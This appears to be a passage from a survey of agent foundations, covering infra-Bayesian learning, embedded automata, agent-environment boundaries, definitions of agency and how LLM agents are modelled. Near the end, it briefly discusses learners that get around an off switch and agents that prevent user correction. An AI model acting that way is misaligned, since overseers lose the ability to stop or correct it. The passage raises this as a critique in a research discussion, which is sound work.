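| take both boxes | Nirvana | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The least favourable environment never leads to Nirvana, so it is always the one in which the prediction is right, and the agent takes one box. Its choice doesn't rely on reaching Nirvana, which only makes wrong predictions irrelevant.

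With an infinite reward, the trick works only for policies that don't randomise. An agent that takes one box 99% of the time would have a 1% chance of Nirvana in the first environment and some chance in the second, so its expected reward would be infinite even in the worst case. Treating Nirvana as receiving the highest ordinary reward forever is mathematically more elegant, but it covers fewer problems. Appel later wrote that the trick had started as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now follows from the mathematics in its most elegant form.

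*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a working agent that handles Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The transparent box holds \$1, and the opaque box holds \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent takes only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and both boxes when it is below, which is optimal. But this tests only how the agent chooses a policy, not how it learns, because the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance.

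### Is the worst case too cautious?

Most of the world isn't adversarial, so an agent that plans for the worst may give up a lot of reward unnecessarily. The same paper measures this with two levers, which give a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the better lever also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent leaves that probability unspecified. Regret in the table is how much less an agent earned than one that knew everything would have.

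| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes. But when nearly all worlds are safe, its regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse lever adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent must have pulled it about 99 times.

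Appel and Kosoy's framework contains a reply. They measure an agent against what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis $M$. Over $T$ rounds, its regret is

$$R_T = T \cdot \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

where $M(a)$ is the set of distributions that the hypothesis allows after action $a$. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each describes only part of the world. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis must do about as well as the most favourable true one promises.

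In the example with the bits, suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that every odd bit is 1. If that is true, so is the vaguer hypothesis about the even bits. The vague hypothesis guarantees 1.6 per pair and the precise one 2, so a low-regret agent will eventually earn close to 2. It falls back on passing only if the odd bits break the pattern.

This is a good reply when the agent has a suitable hypothesis and can tolerate the losses from testing it. To keep its regret low, the agent has to try actions that would be good if a favourable hypothesis were true. It therefore assumes the worst within each hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis holds. Such an agent would sometimes pull the risky lever and lose 1,000 to find out what kind of world it was in. The agent in the experiment avoided this because the researchers had put the safe and risky worlds into a single hypothesis.

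How the modeller groups possibilities can matter even more. Suppose a meteor might destroy everything whatever the agent does. Treating the meteor as a separate hypothesis lowers the value of every plan equally, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the modeller groups it with the ordinary worlds in one set, every plan has the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

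### How fast such agents learn

Kosoy's 2024 paper introduced *robust bandits*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. For a large class of these problems, she proved that an agent can keep its regret over $T$ rounds proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constant factors, regret is about 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

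Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025. Their agent knows how rewards depend on its actions and observations, and the world obeys at least one of its hypotheses in every round. The adversary may respond to the whole past, but its options for a given action are always the same. No mistake can make later rounds worse, so the theory doesn't cover mistakes with lasting effects, such as drinking the whisky or replacing one's own program.

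The agent makes predictions by running a betting market, an idea partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions don't fit it. These bettors can't always stop the market from overestimating rewards. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a lever's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is too high, but it fits the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor makes no money from the error. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates the agent's rewards.

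They apply this to MDPs in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a set. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}$$

up to constants and logarithms, if expected total rewards satisfy a bound of 1. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the new bound is about $632\sqrt{T}$, so it takes about 40 million episodes to guarantee an average loss below 0.1. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, which is awkward for a theory about agents with too little computing power.

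*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a case in which the agent can learn efficiently. The agent's actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis might specify the sum of two meter readings for each position of a dial, but not their difference. Some of the average outcomes that satisfy the equations must also always lie well inside the ball of outcomes.

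Their agent records the combinations of action and average outcome it has seen. It plays the action with the best worst case according to this record, and repeats it until the average outcome is clearly new. Then it adds the new combination to the record and chooses again. The agent never learns the parts of the equations that the adversary doesn't use, but it doesn't need them. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and keeps regret near $\sqrt{T}$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

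Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out a polynomial-time solution. This happens, for example, if the outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. Even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis then can't efficiently find its best action. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where planning is easy but learning is hard. So even a hypothesis that leaves most of the world open can require too much computation for an agent to learn it or plan with it.

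### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

All of these hypotheses are about what the agent will observe after its actions, so the agent still has a privileged role in its own model. Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes that role. Its hypotheses are credal sets that jointly cover the state of the physical universe and the outputs of programs. One can derive from a hypothesis which programs the universe is running. The agent locates itself by finding its own program among them, and there may be more than one copy. Its goals concern which programs run and what they output, so they don't have to mention its observations.

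This comes closer to Emmy's situation than AIXI does. It also puts an odd restriction on goals, because the agent can never prefer that a program not run. The theory defines what such an agent should do but gives no practical way to compute it.

### Learning that never ends

An infra-Bayesian agent uses hypotheses that are true but incomplete. An agent can also use a model that is false nearly everywhere and keep correcting it. The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton justified this approach in 2024 with the *big world hypothesis* that the world is much bigger than the agent. An agent that lacks the capacity for the best fixed solution should keep adapting an approximate one to its current situation.

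Suppose an agent moves slowly along the curve $y = x^2$ from $x = 0$ to $x = 10$ and can only store a straight line. The best single line for the whole trip is $10x - 16.7$, which is typically off by about 7.5. If the agent instead keeps replacing its line with the tangent at its current position, its prediction one unit ahead is off by only 1.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues criticise the field for treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. They would rather study agents that never stop adapting. They leave open how to evaluate such agents and whether standard measures such as regret still apply.

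Abel and a different group of co-authors defined *continual reinforcement learning* in 2023. They split a learning agent into a set of simpler behaviours (such as all the policies that a given neural network can represent) and a rule for choosing among them, much as Bowling and Elelimy later did. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it keeps the same behaviour. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning.

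Whether a problem requires endless learning depends on the set of behaviours available to the agent. The agent on the curve has to keep learning if the set contains only straight lines, but if it also includes parabolas, the agent can find $x^2$ and stop. Researchers who want to study endless learning have therefore usually limited the agent by hand, for example by restricting its memory, computing time or energy use.

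### An automaton inside the Game of Life

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider such limits arbitrary and hard to enforce. They instead limit the agent by embedding it in its environment, so that it is built from a finite part of that environment.

Lewandowski and colleagues give John Conway's Game of Life as an example of a suitable environment. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's new colour at each step depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. With this rule, the grid can simulate any computer program. They call an environment *universal-local* if it can run every program and all its cells follow the same rule, based on a finite neighbourhood.

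The agent is an *embedded automaton*, which consists of three groups of cells and two functions:

- input cells, whose contents $x$ are the agent's observation;
- internal cells, whose contents $\theta$ are its memory;
- output cells, whose contents $y$ are its action;
- a policy $y = \pi(x;\theta)$ and a learning rule $\theta' = u(x;\theta)$.

The grid's rule carries out both functions. The automaton has finitely many internal cells, however large it is, so there are always behaviours it can't produce. With 20 two-coloured cells, for instance, it has about a million internal states, and if its input never changes it must start repeating itself within about that many steps. The grid has no such limit. At any size, the automaton also can't observe or change anything smaller than a cell, and the grid may need several steps to carry out one of the automaton's steps.

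### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for which such an agent can always use more capacity. Let $K(z)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $z$, and $K(z \mid w)$ the length of the shortest one that prints $z$ when given $w$. The agent's *interactivity* is

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

where past and future are the sequences of its inputs and outputs. An agent that outputs 0 forever has almost no interactivity because its future is simple. An agent that outputs coin tosses has almost none either, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. To score highly, behaviour must be complex and still follow from what came before.

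They argue that an agent's maximum interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, up to a constant. The upper limit relies on the agent generating its own behaviour, so that the behaviour can't be more complex than the agent. That seems to hold only when the inputs add no complexity. A tiny automaton that watches a very long random sequence repeat would have high interactivity, because the sequence is complex and the past predicts it perfectly.

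They also conclude that an agent is suboptimal if it stops learning, but their argument for automata counts every change of internal state as learning. By that standard, a music box that repeats a long and complicated tune would count as always learning.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so in practice they use prediction errors. The agent has a predictor that estimates its future behaviour. At each step, the researchers freeze one copy of the predictor and let another keep learning. Interactivity is then the difference between their squared errors over the next $T$ steps:

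$$\sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \Big( \delta^2_{t+k}(\text{frozen}) - \delta^2_{t+k}(\text{learning}) \Big)$$

If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is 0. A nonzero score therefore requires endless learning, but only because the score measures improvement. An agent with an ordinary goal, such as collecting rewards, might not need to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues do speculate, however, that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour that requires no more interactivity than that.

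### Linear networks keep going

Their experiments have no external environment. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chooses the next action. Its predictor is linear, and its policy is a neural network of up to four layers, trained on imagined sequences of 10 actions. The policy has to find actions that the frozen predictor gets wrong and the learning predictor gets right.

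They compared networks built with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component that replaces negative numbers with 0, to deep linear networks, which have several layers and no nonlinear components between them. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity, and its actions followed a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave for a short time, but only one that kept learning could follow it for longer, much as with the tangents to the curve.

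Wider linear networks did slightly better and deeper ones did much better, though their scores also oscillated more. A stack of linear layers can't compute anything that a single linear layer can't, so the benefit of depth must come from how the network learns.

The researchers acknowledge that unstable training may explain part of the gap. To train the policy, they had to trace the effects of each change through 10 imagined steps, so a four-layer network behaved in training like one with 40 layers, which can make training unstable. The result also comes from one small artificial task, so it doesn't show that linear networks are better at continual learning in general.

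### Back to a POMDP

Lewandowski and colleagues start with an agent made of the same cells as its world, but they prove that under one condition the agent faces an ordinary POMDP. The POMDP's states are the configurations of the whole grid. There are infinitely many, but they can be numbered because only finitely many cells are ever non-blank. The observations are the contents of the input cells, and the actions are the contents of the output cells.

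The condition concerns the edge of the agent's memory. In the Game of Life, a cell's colour after one step depends on the 3 × 3 square around it, and after two steps on the 5 × 5 square. Let $\Theta$ be the internal cells, $X$ the input cells, and $b^k(\Theta)$ the surrounding cells that determine what happens to the internal cells over $k$ steps. The proof requires that for some $k$

$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

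so nothing outside can reach the agent's memory within one of its steps except through its input.

Suppose the input cells cover only the left side of the memory, and a glider (a small pattern that travels across the grid) hits the right side. Like the whisky, it changes the agent's memory without being an observation. The modeller can restore the condition by counting all the surrounding cells as input, which makes the crash an observation and the damage part of the learning rule $u$. But $u$ is then whatever the grid does to that block of cells, and the block still counts as the agent after the glider has reduced it to debris.

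The states of this POMDP also include the agent's own memory, so the rule of the grid already determines its next action. To find out what a different action would do, someone has to overwrite the agent's output cells and let the grid run. This gives a definite answer for every action, which the agent in the five-and-ten problem lacked. However, if the grid also contains a copy of the agent, overwriting one agent's output leaves the other's unchanged, so an agent that follows this method takes the thousand in the prisoner's dilemma between twins.

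## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

Anyone who writes down an MDP must first decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the environment. A modeller also picked the block of cells that counted as the agent in the embedded automaton in the Game of Life, and nothing in either model justifies where the boundary was drawn.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual rule that anything the agent can't change at will is part of the environment. This puts the boundary well inside a robot's body. The robot with the battery can't change its wheels, its camera or its charge by deciding to, so they are all part of the environment, and the agent is only the part that picks the commands. The reward is also part of the environment, even if a circuit inside the robot calculates it, because an agent that could set its own reward at will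 would have no task. Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary can lie in different places for different purposes.

The rule suits an engineer who knows what a program is supposed to control. It is less useful for finding an agent, because applying it requires already knowing what is doing the changing. It can also leave very little inside the agent. The drunk agent in the gridworld can't choose its movements at will, so they count as part of the environment, and only its intended moves belong to the agent. On a strict reading of "at will", even the intended moves count as environment, since the agent's program and inputs determine them.

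### What changes when the boundary moves

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it further. This step could count as part of the agent or the environment, and the program runs identically in both cases. But *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice changes the optimal value function and the optimal policy, which researchers usually treat as facts about the problem.

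Suppose two equally common screens differ only in a detail that disappears when the image is shrunk. The player earns 1 for pressing left on the first screen and right on the second, and 0 otherwise. If the shrinking is part of the agent, the optimal policy averages 1, so a program that averages 0.5 is far from optimal. If the shrinking is part of the environment, no policy can average more than 0.5, so the same program is optimal.

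Mathematical guarantees can change as well. In Jiang's example, there are two equally likely situations and only one action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. A program predicts 0.5 in both. If the modeller treats them as a single situation with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the modeller keeps them separate, each prediction is off by 0.5, and the guarantee falls to

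$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$$

which is worthless, since the reward is never negative. Jiang repairs the analysis by referring to states only through the program's own predictions about them, and the guarantee is then 0.5 wherever the boundary lies. The average reward of a fixed policy from the start of the game doesn't depend on the boundary either, because one can measure it by running the policy many times.

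The boundary also matters when one program learns from another. A planner can save and reload the entire memory of a simulated game, including its random number generator, so nothing in the game is random to the planner. Suppose the game gives a reward of 1 for guessing a coin toss correctly, 0 for guessing wrong, and 0.6 for passing. The planner always guesses correctly. A learner that sees only the screen and copies the planner's mix of guesses averages 0.5, less than the 0.6 it would get by passing. Jiang shows that demonstrations by an optimal player can be completely useless to a learner that sees less.

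### Cartesian frames

Instead of looking for the right boundary, one can study all the possible ones. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) presents a theory for this that Garrabrant, one of the creators of Alexei and Emmy, developed. A frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ consists of

- a set $A$ of options for the agent;
- a set $E$ of options for the environment;
- a table that gives the resulting world $a \cdot e$ in $W$ for each pair of options.

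Suppose the agent can carry an umbrella or leave it at home, and the environment can produce rain or sun. The first two rows of this table are a complete frame, and the other two give the agent more options.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| carry it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
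| carry it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Let $S$ be a set of worlds, such as those with an umbrella. The agent can *control* $S$ if it has one option that always leads to a world in $S$ and another that never does. With only the first two rows, the agent controls whether it has the umbrella. It doesn't control the weather, since both rows contain a rainy world and a sunny one.

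The agent can *observe* $S$ if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option that gives the same result as $a_0$ whenever the world is in $S$ and the same result as $a_1$ whenever it isn't. With two rows, the agent can't observe the rain, because it has no option to carry the umbrella if it rains and leave it otherwise. With all four rows, it can observe the rain and also gains control over whether the umbrella suits the weather, since the third row guarantees this and the fourth prevents it.

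Observation in this sense is a fact about which options the agent has, so a frame can describe an agent without an input channel or the fixed stream of observations that an MDP or AIXI requires. This definition also means that an agent can never both observe and control the same thing. If an agent that controls whether it has the umbrella could also observe this, it would have the option "leave it if I have it, and take it if I don't", which no possible world can satisfy.

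A *morphism* relates two frames by translating the options of the first agent into options of the second, and the second environment's options back into the first's, so that the resulting worlds agree. The agent with two rows translates into the agent with four, but not the other way round, because the smaller table has nothing to match "carry it only if it rains". (Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces.)

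The theory has no rule for choosing a frame, though, and the choice can determine the answer to the question being studied. For example, the four possible worlds in Newcomb's problem can be arranged in at least two ways. In the table below, the first two columns form one frame and the last two form another.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
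| take one box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 | \$1,001,000 |

In the first frame, taking both boxes is better in each column, which is the causal theorist's argument. In the second, taking one box is much better if the prediction is right. Both frames contain the same worlds. The modeler still has to specify which frame describes the agent's real options, how likely each column is, and what the agent wants.

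### Is a thermostat an agent?

When we use a frame, we assume that some part of the world has options. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide when to treat a system as having them. We take the *intentional stance* towards a system when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which this makes sense.

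Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the idea into a calculation. A *device* description says how a system responds to its inputs. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it well, apart from occasional mistakes. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the probabilities that all the device descriptions and all the agent descriptions, suitably weighted, give to the behaviour someone has observed. If both kinds are equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule gives

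$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were tables of reactions to the cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, and the agent descriptions assumed it was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test found it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It counted as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was harder to explain as a series of reactions than as an attempt to reach the balloon.

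In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as an agent if the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal, and as a device if they didn't. The classification therefore depends on the descriptions available to the observer, and Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, and both predict what it does.

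The weights cause another problem if the device descriptions include every program, because some programs work out the best action for a given goal. Describing any agent as a device then adds only limited complexity, which blurs the distinction between agents and devices. Penalising slow programs helps, but the penalty does not count the planning built into agent descriptions, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, which gives the observer another choice to make.

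An experiment can distinguish cases that look the same in ordinary behaviour. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their causal model pairs each ordinary variable, such as the temperature or the heater's switch, with a *mechanism* variable that represents the rule determining its value. The test is to change one of these rules and see whether the rule for the system's actions changes in response.

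Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that switching it on cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its rule hasn't adapted, so by this test it isn't an agent. But if the engineers had known about the wiring before they built the thermostat, they would have given it the opposite rule. If the test includes the design process, the rule does adapt, and the thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. Similarly, a Q-learning robot adapts while it is learning, but once someone freezes its table of values, it counts as an agent only if the test includes its training.

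*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can find an agent in a model that includes the mechanism variables and find none in an essentially identical model that leaves them out. It also criticises the assumption that some variables are already known to represent the agent's utility. The paper favours a graded measure, based on prediction, over a yes-or-no verdict.

One can also look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine that changes its internal state in response to inputs and produces an output that depends only on that state. They ask whether there is a POMDP, and a way of matching each internal state to a belief about the POMDP's hidden state, such that

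- each input moves the machine to a state whose belief is the one that Bayes' rule requires;
- the output in each state is the optimal action for the matching belief.

If so, they call the machine and the POMDP together an agent.

A simple thermostat has two internal states, one for each possible last reading, "cold" or "warm". We can interpret these as certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm. Suppose that in a POMDP the readings are accurate, heating warms a cold room, a warm room gives a reward, and heating carries a small penalty for fuel. With suitable numbers, the best policy is to heat only when the room is cold, so the thermostat meets the definition. It still does if someone disconnects the heater, because the definition requires the beliefs to be consistent but not true.

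This definition is too easy to satisfy, because any deterministic machine, such as a clock, meets it. We can choose a POMDP in which the hidden state is the machine's own internal state, the inputs arrive at random, and the reward is 1 for whatever output the machine produces in that state. The machine then always has the right belief and always acts optimally. Excluding clocks would require allowing only some POMDPs, and the definition doesn't specify which ones. Yet the definition also excludes any system that follows Bayes' rule only approximately. Biehl and Virgo present it as an example of the kind of answer they are looking for and don't claim that it covers all agents.

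### Agents as patterns

All of these tests assume that somebody has already picked out a system or a list of variables. In a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, it isn't obvious what to pick. A glider is a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after twelve steps it occupies none of the cells it started in. If a modeller defines the agent as a fixed block of cells, the glider soon moves out of it. The same problem arises more slowly with a living body, because it replaces much of its material.

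Biehl's thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents* (2017), argues that the usual agent-environment loop is too restrictive because the agent occupies the same variables at all times and in every possible history. A glider in the Game of Life, by contrast, moves and in many histories never forms. Biehl instead treats an entity as a pattern in space and time. He proposes that a pattern counts as an entity if, roughly, each of its parts makes every other part more probable.

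Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define what it means for a pattern to act, even though the grid's rule already determines what happens. They compare the pattern with a different one that could have occupied the same cells in the same surroundings. If the two would differ at the next step, either in the contents of their cells or in which cells they occupy, the pattern performs an action. No one could have predicted the action from the surroundings alone, since they are identical in both cases. Biehl and Polani show that the ordinary loop is a special case in which only the contents can differ.

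This definition requires only that an action be unpredictable from outside, so random noise could count as one. Biehl and Polani rely on a sensible choice of patterns and a future definition of goals to exclude noise. Their definitions of action and perception work for almost any set of patterns, so the modeller still has to decide which patterns are entities.

A better-known proposal uses statistics to find the boundary. A *Markov blanket* around a set of variables is a second set such that, once we know its state, learning about anything outside gives us no more information about the inside. For the circuit inside a thermostat, the blanket might consist of the temperature reading and the heater's switch. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made such blankets central to his *free energy principle*, which holds that the inside of a system with a lasting blanket behaves as if it were inferring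 what is outside. Biehl and Virgo point out that in the original version, the system's model comes from its actual environment, so the two can't differ. A thermostat with a disconnected heater, which has consistent but false beliefs on Biehl and Virgo's account, is therefore hard for that version to describe.

Critics doubt that a Markov blanket is enough to define an agent's boundary. In 2021, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that Markov blankets began as a tool for reasoning with statistical models, and that treating them as the physical edges of agents requires additional philosophical premises. The same year, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found that different papers define the blanket in ways that aren't equivalent, and that important steps in the original argument fail without further assumptions.

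### Does agency depend on the observer?

Whether a system is an agent may always depend on choices such as where to draw its boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

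- *Boundary*: the physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- *Source of action*: Kenton and colleagues say themselves that their test is relative to the variables in the causal model.
- *Goal*: even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. A reward of zero for everything is compatible with any behaviour at all, so someone has to decide which goals are meaningful.
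- *Adaptation*: a working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but its rule stays the same. Whether it adapts depends on which kind of change counts.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. They also admit that the boundary may be a special case, since choosing a boundary may just mean choosing which system to talk about.

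Their examples make a good case that judging whether something is an agent requires these choices, but not that all choices are equally good. If we prefer the frame that predicts best, as they suggest we might, then anyone who can describe the circling triangle as either an agent or a device should call it a device. The verdict would still depend on the observer's abilities, because someone who could calculate the motion of every atom in a cat would predict nothing better by assuming that it wants food.

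Hamidi and Deacon want an account of agency that doesn't rely on an observer. This is at odds with the argument about frames, though their paper doesn't reply to it directly. A reinforcement learning agent gets its reward function from an engineer, so in their view its standards of success are not its own. Adding a reward for curiosity only replaces one human-designed objective with another. An animal's rewards come from the needs of its body, and those come from evolution. But evolution can't begin until something maintains and reproduces itself, so they look for the origin of agency in physics.

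Keeping a stable form isn't enough. A candle flame does that, but it uses up its fuel as fast as it can and so destroys the conditions it depends on. Hamidi and Deacon propose *autogenesis*, a theory Deacon developed with others. Its simplest model is a virus-like particle in which two chemical processes support each other. In one, catalysts help produce each other. In the other, molecules assemble into a container. The catalysts also produce the material for the container, which closes around them and keeps them from running out of control. When something damages the container, the catalysts rebuild it.

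Such a particle can succeed or fail at continuing to exist, although nobody gave it that goal. Hamidi and Deacon consider it a minimal agent with an unambiguous distinction between itself and everything else. This gives a reason to prefer one boundary to another, which neither Sutton and Barto's rule nor a Cartesian frame provides. But the boundary is less clear while the container is broken and its contents are mixing with the surroundings. Hamidi and Deacon reply, in effect, that the relationship between the two processes persists, not any particular molecules. That makes the particle a pattern, like a glider, and leaves open how much damage it can suffer before it becomes a different one.

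Hamidi and Deacon concede that self-maintenance alone doesn't explain human agency, and that they haven't shown how a similar process would work in a brain. But they claim that any theory of human agency needs self-maintenance as a foundation. It is harder to accept as a requirement for agency in general. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the neural network in AlphaGo, the go-playing program. Saying "it wants to win" describes the network far more briefly than listing its weights, yet the network does nothing to maintain itself. The robot with the battery does slightly more, since it recharges itself, but it can't rebuild a worn-out battery and it didn't decide that a full one was worth having. By Hamidi and Deacon's standard, the robot's goals belong to its makers, however well those goals predict what it will do.

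## Do these gaps matter for building and understanding AI systems?

Most AI agents that companies build today are language models connected to tools. The model writes text, other software carries out any commands in it and adds the results, and the model continues from there. Researchers who train such agents still describe them with MDPs and POMDPs. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses both to define the field. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) treats coding and tool use as POMDPs whose only reward comes at the end, for completing the task. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a POMDP in which each action depends on the entire history.

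### The language model as the policy

In a report on its M2 language models, the AI company MiniMax (2026) defines the policy as the language model and the environment as everything outside the model's text generation. The environment therefore includes the agent's memory and its *harness*, the software that controls what happens between calls to the language model.

- The state $s_t$ is the text the language model can currently see, such as its instructions, the earlier conversation and the results from tools.
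- The action $a_t$ is one complete response, which may contain reasoning, a command, a request to shorten the visible text, or a message to a sub-agent.
- The next state is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is what comes back from the tools. The function $f$ may add to the text, cut it or rewrite it completely.

Strictly speaking, this isn't an MDP. Suppose the agent changes a file and the harness later cuts all mention of the change. Two runs can then have the same visible text but different files, so that "run the tests" succeeds in one and fails in the other. The visible text is a limited summary of the past, like the agent state in Dong and colleagues' work, and the files are part of a hidden state.

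The mistake does little harm, because the training method works without the Markov property. It makes a response more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than a baseline, and less likely if they were lower. The method uses rewards from complete runs, so it doesn't require solving a Bellman equation.

MiniMax also addresses the loop's assumption that calculation takes no time. Part of the reward depends on how long the agent takes compared with a reference time, so an agent that runs two tools at once gets a higher reward than one that runs them in turn. MiniMax built its latest version, M2.7, without a theory of embedded agents, and by the company's own measurements it solves about 56% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark.

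### Is reward enough?

Some researchers expect the same approach to achieve much more. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and associated abilities such as knowledge and perception can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Pursuing even a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. On this view, if an agent must model itself or predict its copies to earn reward, it should learn to do so without anyone first developing a theory of self-models.

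Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation for agents that learn from years of their own experience. They also address two of the gaps. Unlike a fixed program, a learning agent can find a way around broken hardware, and users can correct a wrong reward. They suggest a reward function that combines several measurements and adapts to the user's feedback. For someone who wants to get fitter, these could include heart rate, sleep and steps.

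The first answer works for a broken camera but not for damage to the part that learns, such as the soap that erased the agent's memory in Miles's experiments. A learner that gets around whatever lowers its reward may also get around an off switch, as Sarsa did in the gridworld. The second answer assumes that the agent will let the user correct it, but an agent that foresees the correction may have reason to prevent it. Silver and Sutton concede that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

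The hypothesis in *Reward is enough* is also about what maximising reward would produce, but learning algorithms don't always maximise it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that compares actions ends up with a reward of 5 when it could get 10.

### Does agency have a simple theory?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a different reason to doubt that the gaps deserve so much attention. He thinks there may be no neat theory to fill them. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in 2018 for the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, but nobody can write a formula like that for an organism's evolutionary fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspects that intelligence is more like fitness,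 since human brains and neural networks are both messy.

The best program for an agent with limited computing power may have no short description. Matrix multiplication offers some support for this. The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices fits in a few lines, but the methods that need fewer steps for very large matrices are far more complicated, even though the problem is simple to state.

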